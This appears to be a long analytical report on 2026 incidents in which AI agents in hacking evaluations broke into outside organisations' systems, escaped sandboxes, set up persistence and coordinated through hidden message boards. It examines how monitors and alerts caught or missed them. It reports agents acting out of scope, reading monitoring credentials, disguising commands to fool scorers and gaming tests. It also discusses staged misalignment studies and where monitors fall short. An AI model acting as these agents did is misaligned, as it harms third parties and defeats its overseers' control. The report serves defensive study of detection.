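Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, describes an episode close to the kind of hidden agent this reference covers. A suspicious member of the public ran some of the agent's code in an isolated container, where the agent briefly had full control and tried to establish persistence. It obtained no credentials, and AISI found no evidence that it got out. Nobody had asked it to stay on a bystander's machine, but this was one attempt in one container and doesn't show how often agents would try.

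AISI had general security monitoring but no monitor built to follow this test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, the security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but the unauthorised activity dated back to 25 July. The agents' transcripts already contained much of the evidence, but nobody had read it. An unusual route out of the network triggered the alert, not the false identities or the messages to strangers. An ordinary connection to the same website would probably not have triggered it, because the test allowed internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute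 paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid outsiders because it assumed this was unnecessary. No agent tried to break out of the test environment into AISI's own systems. The tests are therefore evidence that an agent may intrude on other people's machines to complete an assigned task, but they gave no sign that any agent wanted to escape.

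### Do staged scenarios prompt the behaviour?

Researchers often build a scenario to see whether a model will misbehave, so a high rate of misbehavior may reflect the scenario more than the model. The self-replication paper cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that setup. It also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a cluster and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

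Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in its own simulations from that summer, its researchers "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment." Such tests can establish that a behaviour is possible, but they can't be used to predict how many agents in everyday use will misbehave.

AISI's July runs partly answer the objection. The agents targeted real outsiders, which nobody had arranged and which surprised the organisers. But the agents were doing a hacking exercise with their filters off, which is very different from routine work such as processing invoices.

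Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulation to test whether the agent had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such insertions, Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in every sample. Asked separately about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 samples.

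A mistake about who was real therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. The researchers suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

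They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
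| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also appear in the July table, and their simulated rates are roughly two and a half to three times their rates on the live internet. The two tests counted different things, and every simulated run began with a message describing failed attempts, which may have pushed the agents towards desperate measures. Still, the two models ranked in the same order in the simulation as in the real incident.

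Test results can be too high or too low when a model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may partly explain their low rates. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs, so its 60% rate is harder to dismiss as a reaction to being tested. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning, and reports that such reasoning has decreased with successive model releases.

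When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other models' reasoning was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's result of zero may therefore depend on the obstacles, and could be different on a server with fewer of them.

### Adding a monitor to the experiment

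Few of these experiments account for monitoring in their scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on motives that diverge from what people intended, ability to cause harm, and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A model that scored 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1 would get 0.2 overall, and halving its ability to evade monitoring would halve that result. Huang and colleagues note that METR and Anthropic similarly assess means, motive and opportunity together in their risk reports.

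To check whether the score predicts failures, they built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, 400 cases in all. GPT-4.1 acted as the monitor and read the record of each finished run. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and the monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the combined score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Matching scores with failures scenario by scenario gave a weaker correlation of 0.57.

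The correlation is based on only 13 models, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent and five of the 13 are versions of Qwen. The scenarios were also staged around harmful objectives, so the failure rates don't show how often an agent would adopt such an objective without being asked.

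The failure rate combines how often a model completes the harmful objective with how often the monitor misses it, and a defender would want to know these separately. If a model completes the objective in 40% of cases and the monitor misses a quarter of those cases, the failure rate is 10%. A model that completes the objective in 10% of cases and always escapes notice has the same rate but is much harder to catch. The rate also depends on which monitor is used. GPT-4.1 had often dismissed real attacks in the alert triage tests, and a stronger model might miss fewer. Even a monitor that read finished runs perfectly would raise the alarm only after the agent had acted.

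This kind of monitoring also needs a transcript, which the owner of a third-party server usually doesn't have, and the transcript may not be reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning included a justification for its actions. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with a list of permitted targets would not have to rely on such a justification. In AISI's July tests, it could have flagged any message to a person outside the exercise, regardless of the agent's reasoning about that person.

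## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, alert by alert

AISI's staff stopped their agents within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI ran a similar hacking test earlier that month, and its staff had seen several warning signs over the preceding weeks without permanently stopping the agents. OpenAI's technical report dates the main events to the minute, in UTC, so readers can follow which records existed, which alerts fired and how people responded.

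The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require an agent to find and exploit a software weakness. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. They could install software from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many of the agents used the same credential for it.

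### Files and messages, 20 April to 26 May

The earliest known sign is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. OpenAI seems to have found it late in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in early August, and its account begins with a file written on 8 May. The technical report, published three weeks after the talk, moved the start back to 20 April. It calls the April file the earliest confirmed one of 2026, so there may have been others before it.

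On 12 May an agent in training needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so an access log would have shown only permitted activity. The content of the notes was the sign of a problem, because requests for help don't belong on a package server. OpenAI could have noticed them by comparing new files with the packages it expected on the server.

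Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on the evening of 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

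### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to find out which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

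The detector had therefore worked, as had most of the investigation. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but a hacking test is expected to produce hacking alerts, and staff who have found an authorised cause may see no need to go further. Many alerts in Yang and colleagues' study likewise matched a rule correctly but had a business explanation. Here the explanation covered only part of the agents' activity, because they had permission to attack the software in their tasks but not Artifactory or the surrounding network. A list of permitted targets would have given the responders a clear reason to stop the run.

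### An outage, a rebuild and a new way out

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning. It no longer gave new jobs the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the weakness that the agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

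At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an attempt succeeded, about 47 hours after the new server came online. A failed outside connection from a package server is worth checking when the server has just been rebuilt because of an intrusion, but OpenAI's account mentions no alert for the failures or the success.

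By that afternoon the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. That averages about nine a minute, on a server meant to supply software. Simply counting new entries would probably have shown something unusual.

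### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 on 11 July a Hugging Face server processed a malicious dataset and returned secret information from its own configuration. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, and OpenAI reports that they went from controlling one process to administering several clusters in under 13 hours.

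Hugging Face published its technical timeline of the intrusion as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by the Italian technology company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the last action at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. That was 46 hours after the first command and 57.6 hours (2.4 days) after the first secrets leaked. The longer figure is consistent with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which reports two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

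Hugging Face therefore found the intruders much faster than the victims in Mandiant's cases, who took a median of 14 days, but not soon enough to keep them out of its clusters. According to noze, several layers of its security raised alerts during the attack, but the systems ranked them too low, and nobody had a single picture of the intrusion as it developed. Hugging Face says its AI triage separated real signals from noise, and that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late.

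The summary gives times for many of the agents' actions but none for the alerts or for the first response by a person, so we can't tell from it how long staff took to react. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face later improved its paging so that a severe signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week," which suggests the weekend caused some delay. But the defenders intervened before the incident ended, since the agents rebuilt their access whenever someone closed one route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

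### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions from accounts belonging to Artifactory. This was the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents. As in the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases, unusual use of a credential exposed the intrusion. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents gained a great deal in the meantime.

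| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned hacking challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

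The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI reports that agents read these credentials but does not report that they used them. But an agent that could interfere with the sensors might have made later records unreliable, and this became possible less than three hours after the same tool raised an alert.

OpenAI's three alerts all came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. Three alerts are too few to show that staffing affected the response, but they do show that agents keep working when most of the people who might stop them are at home.

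### What 90, 22 and 11 days measure

How long did the agents go undetected? The answer depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting event | Days until 19 July | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| First unexpected file, 20 April | 90 | How long evidence existed before an alert ended the activity |
| First message between agents, 12 May | 68 | How long the agents had been communicating |
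| Internal team's observation, about 26 May | 54 | How long somebody at the company had known of a problem |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | 22 | How long the activity continued after security staff had investigated it |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 11 | How long the agents used the access that led to Hugging Face |

Ninety days is the right figure for deciding how long to keep logs. If Artifactory's records had covered only the last 60 days, investigators in July would have found nothing from before 20 May and would have missed the first messages. But different agents, running different models, were active in April and July, and the rebuild interrupted their access, so the 90 days are not the dwell time of one intruder.

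The 22 days measure a failure of response, because a better detector would not have shortened them. The 11-day figure is the closest to an ordinary dwell time for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would put OpenAI slightly below Mandiant's median of 14 days, while 90 days would put it far above. A comparison with breach statistics could therefore make OpenAI look good or bad, depending on which event starts the count.

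For Hugging Face, the date of the break-in matters more. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in, early enough to have made a difference. The 19 July alert came almost six days after the agents' last recorded action on Hugging Face's systems.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. When OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, staff had no indication that it was connected to the intrusion.

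Responders made the connection through stolen credentials. The agents had been storing data in somebody else's account on a service run by a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July responders examined files they had preserved from that account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

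Matching credentials are much stronger evidence of a single intruder than similar methods of attack, because two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to produce the same long random string. A match isn't proof by itself, since more than one intruder can steal the same credential or find it exposed online. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account, and an unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have left all three.

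OpenAI could have kept treating the alert as an internal problem if it had revoked its own systems' credentials and ignored those belonging to others. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning or to OpenAI's job records. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

### What the clean-up removed

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers, all of which the models had created. They wiped and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

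The 22 accounts would have been easy to judge, unlike much of the evidence in this case. An organisation usually has a short list of people and programs that should be administrators, and checking accounts against that list daily would flag each new one.

On 19 July, in a separate run, agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI points out that agents able to do this didn't need to keep a program running on the target. A search for suspicious processes could have found nothing while the agents could still return at any time. Removing programs and accounts would not have been enough to keep them out, so the remedy for this form of persistence is to replace the keys, as Microsoft eventually did after the Storm-0558 intrusion.

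OpenAI also had to find every running copy of the models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. It was an authorised copy that somebody had overlooked. OpenAI needed six more days to find it while searching its own systems, so an unauthorised copy that used few resources might have taken longer to find.

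Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also had to check whether the agents had altered software that other people download. According to noze, Hugging Face's published packages and container images still matched their expected hashes. That is good evidence that nobody had changed the files, provided the expected hashes were stored where the agents couldn't reach them.

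### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, more than two-fifths of them from one day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a base elsewhere |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
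| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, arranging persistence and cleaning up |

The daily figures in noze's summary add up to 17,613 actions. About 28% of them date from 9 and 10 July, before Hugging Face's servers had returned any secrets, and the company could not have counted most of these from its own records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its reconstruction relied on logs the agents had left on their outside base, a customer's container at Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while trying to stop the intrusion and matched them with its own. Without them, its account would have been much less complete, and the total still includes only the actions it could recover.

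At one minute per action, a person would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the records. Hugging Face gave the work to AI models and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

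The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the data. Stolen credentials that a victim misses remain usable unless the victim replaces all its credentials as a precaution. Hugging Face began a broader precautionary replacement.

The two companies' reconstructions differ on when agents began running commands with full control of the Modal container. noze reports that this was happening from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed case at 11:34. The difference of seven and a half hours is small compared with an 11-day interval, but it is longer than the whole delay between the alert and the response on 19 July.

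### What the agents were after

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related test. Wijk and colleagues differ slightly, concluding from the agents' messages and reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

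The agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent had used. A defender with limited staff could begin by checking the runs that have gone on longest without success.

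The agents' stated aims concerned the test, not survival, but they still set up persistence. They created administrator accounts, and noze describes self-restarting programs on eleven of Hugging Face's machines. Keeping access was useful for finishing the task, so a defender shouldn't treat persistence as evidence that an agent wants to stay alive, or assume that an agent that doesn't want to will leave.

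Most of the known concealment was directed at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. Whenever the researchers saw an agent explain why, the purpose was to mislead the scorer and not a person. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent succeeded in making one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The statements may refer to different things, since a log could be intact but misleading if it accurately stored the command an agent sent while the machine carried out another.

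The 90 days provide limited evidence about hidden agents, because the agents in this incident posted thousands of messages where OpenAI's staff could read them and crashed the server they depended on. An agent trying to avoid human attention would probably have left fewer signs.

### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to the full message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly took part, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope. OpenAI describes some agents that refused. Their refusals were also in their reasoning, which no automated monitor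 was reading at the time.

The investigation provides strong evidence of how the agents behaved but little about how OpenAI responded. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observation in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was also missing from their data.

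The sequence of alerts inside OpenAI is therefore known mainly from the company's own account. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also working on OpenAI's response. The account includes decisions that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as letting the run continue on 27 June, which gives some reason to trust it.

### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have worked?

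OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation for risky jobs, two independent layers of network control, more sensors on host machines, and decoys. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons before acting. It already monitored this text in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests behind this incident. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing.

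OpenAI also set time limits for people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If staff had met both limits after the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. Such limits don't guarantee a fast response, since in September an OpenAI training run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert.

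OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often stated their intentions. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token," and added that this might be outside the intended scope. Wijk and colleagues found that agents interested in altering their recorded actions did not seem interested in altering their reasoning.

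But the claim comes from a test on an event that OpenAI had already studied. The company says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind. One risk is reasoning that justifies a harmful act, as in the Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic.

OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with the claim, and that rate affects what share of alerts are real. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents in these tests in the tens of thousands. Suppose 1,200 of 20,000 agents joined the message board, and a monitor catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor would raise 600 real alerts and 188 false ones, so about three in four would be real. In another week with 20,000 agents and no misconduct, it would raise 200 alerts, all of them false.

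The test also assumes that the page would have led somebody to act. On 27 June, people received an alert and found its cause, but let the run continue. The new rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure, but it might not have changed the decision if the on-call staff were confident that the activity belonged to an authorised test.

### Unheeded warnings or overwhelming speed?

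Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the case as a series of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Horatau's *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) goes further and describes it as a failure of ordinary security operations, in which the monitoring worked but the organisation failed. All the isolated agents could reach one shared service with network access, a kind of design that security engineers have known for decades is risky.

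Hugging Face emphasises the speed and number of the agents' actions. Forlini quotes its view that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can try, the speed at which it can replace failed ones, and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret." Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but at 320 an hour on the busiest day, the agents didn't need a high success rate. A human intruder would have needed weeks to make so many failed attempts, which would have given others many more days with a chance to notice.

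The dates fit the first explanation better for OpenAI's delay up to July. Speed can't explain why an observation made in late May never reached the people who needed it, or why a run continued after a correct diagnosis on 27 June. Speed matters more for the later stages. Hugging Face had less than 13 hours, on a Saturday, between the first command on its servers and the loss of several clusters, and OpenAI lost its secrets within three hours of the alert on 19 July. An organisation that takes until the next working day to read an alert would have failed in both cases, even with perfect detectors.

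Acting on a warning alone would not have been enough either. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server down, revoked credentials and fixed the known weakness within hours. But it restarted the tests before it understood how the agents had been working together, and it used the same kind of agents and a package server that could still reach the internet. The agents were back online two days after the rebuild. Stopping the run on 27 June might have ended the same way, unless whoever decided when to restart had learned about the message board from the responders.

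It is also easy to judge the decision of 27 June too harshly, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of earlier alerts that came from hacking tests and turned out to be harmless. The staff on call had good reason to expect another harmless alert if there had already been hundreds, but after only a few, they should have stopped the run over a port sweep outside the assigned targets.

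## Other agent incidents and what outsiders could notice

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led other companies to search their own logs. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the company that had built the tests, about the incidents. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident, and on 6 August, Meta confirmed one. The table lists these cases and the other publicly reported ones.

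| Agent | What it reached | Time unnoticed | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, from a team linked to Alibaba | An outside machine, and accelerators it used for mining | Not stated | A cloud firewall |
| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Six to eight months | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |
| Three other Anthropic models | The systems of three organisations | Up to 16 weeks | Anthropic's log review |
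| An OpenAI model tested by Irregular | A real website | Not stated | Irregular |
| A Meta model tested by Irregular | A third-party service | Not stated | Irregular |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | GitHub, a site that hosts code | Not stated | Frontier Security, the tester |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Public pages, which they used as a message board | Not stated | The wiki's administrator and outside researchers |
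| An OpenAI research model, 20 September | A public chatbot | 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring |

### Live alerts

*Let It Flow* (December 2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the developers' training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Without being asked to, the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the training accelerators for mining.

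The firewall could show that something was wrong on the servers, but the developers needed the agent's logs to see that their own agent was responsible. The UK institute's tests in July also ended after a live alert about outbound traffic.

The OpenAI research model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach it, and monitoring detected this. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

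### Logs that nobody had read

In Anthropic's tests, the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

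The transcripts contained the evidence from the start, but Anthropic generally checked only some of them. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, so a random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a check of 10% would have had about a 47% chance.

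The full review also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, Anthropic says in a later assessment. The search had relied on an AI agent. Staff found the transcripts in August while preparing material for an independent investigation by METR, and in them found the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, far too few for people to find by reading.

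Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. For the rest of these delays of weeks and months, nobody read the evidence, so the delays are not dwell times in the usual sense.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The misuse filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. New monitors that block actions before they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built these after the incidents, so the test is weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

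Irregular's tests of the other companies' models are less well documented. OpenAI (2026) describes a model that, like Opus 4.7, attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to a company statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta learned of this from Irregular. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) quotes Meta's promise of a full retrospective. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long the companies took to detect such behaviour.

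According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 was taking a test of defensive skills when it found that it could reach GitHub. It copied the answers from there without attacking anyone. A tester who checked only the final answer would have recorded a success. Frontier Security, which disclosed the case, recommends auditing what a model did as well as its answer.

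### What the affected outsiders noticed

Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its first report, and neither had detected the activity. The models had used basic techniques that human intruders also use, such as exploiting weak passwords.

PyPI did better, as its automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. But removing a malicious package doesn't require knowing whether a person or an agent uploaded it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review in July.

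The German wiki incident is the clearest case of outsiders noticing an agent's activity. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes messages that OpenAI's agents left there, including some about getting around their restrictions. The administrator was already deleting pages on 19 June, a month before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its hacking tests. Researchers linked the messages to OpenAI partly through visits from internet addresses associated with the company. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion, and that it is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents.

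### What model and cloud providers can see

A model provider receives every request that an agent makes to its service. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a campaign that the company detected from such requests. In mid-September it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, by a group that it judged to be backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and AI agents had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues also report.

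The operators had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic could piece the tasks back together because they passed through its service.

But a provider's records are weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' machines. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the transcripts included false reports of success. An investigator would need the victim's sign-in records to check such a claim.

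A provider's records are also incomplete if an intruder uses models from several companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an intrusion into Mexican government and water systems, discovered in February 2026, in which OpenAI's models were paired with Claude. Each company would have had records of only its own models' activity.

Cloud companies know who opened an account and how that person pays. Bollinger and colleagues consider unusual bills and purchases of computing power useful supporting evidence. The Mythos 5 incident suggests that identity and payment checks can slow an agent down. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first thought it would have to buy a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find the money, and some of those attempts may have left records at payment companies. It then found a free email service. An agent on a captured server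 may not face such checks, because the server's real owner has already passed them.

### Searching public sources

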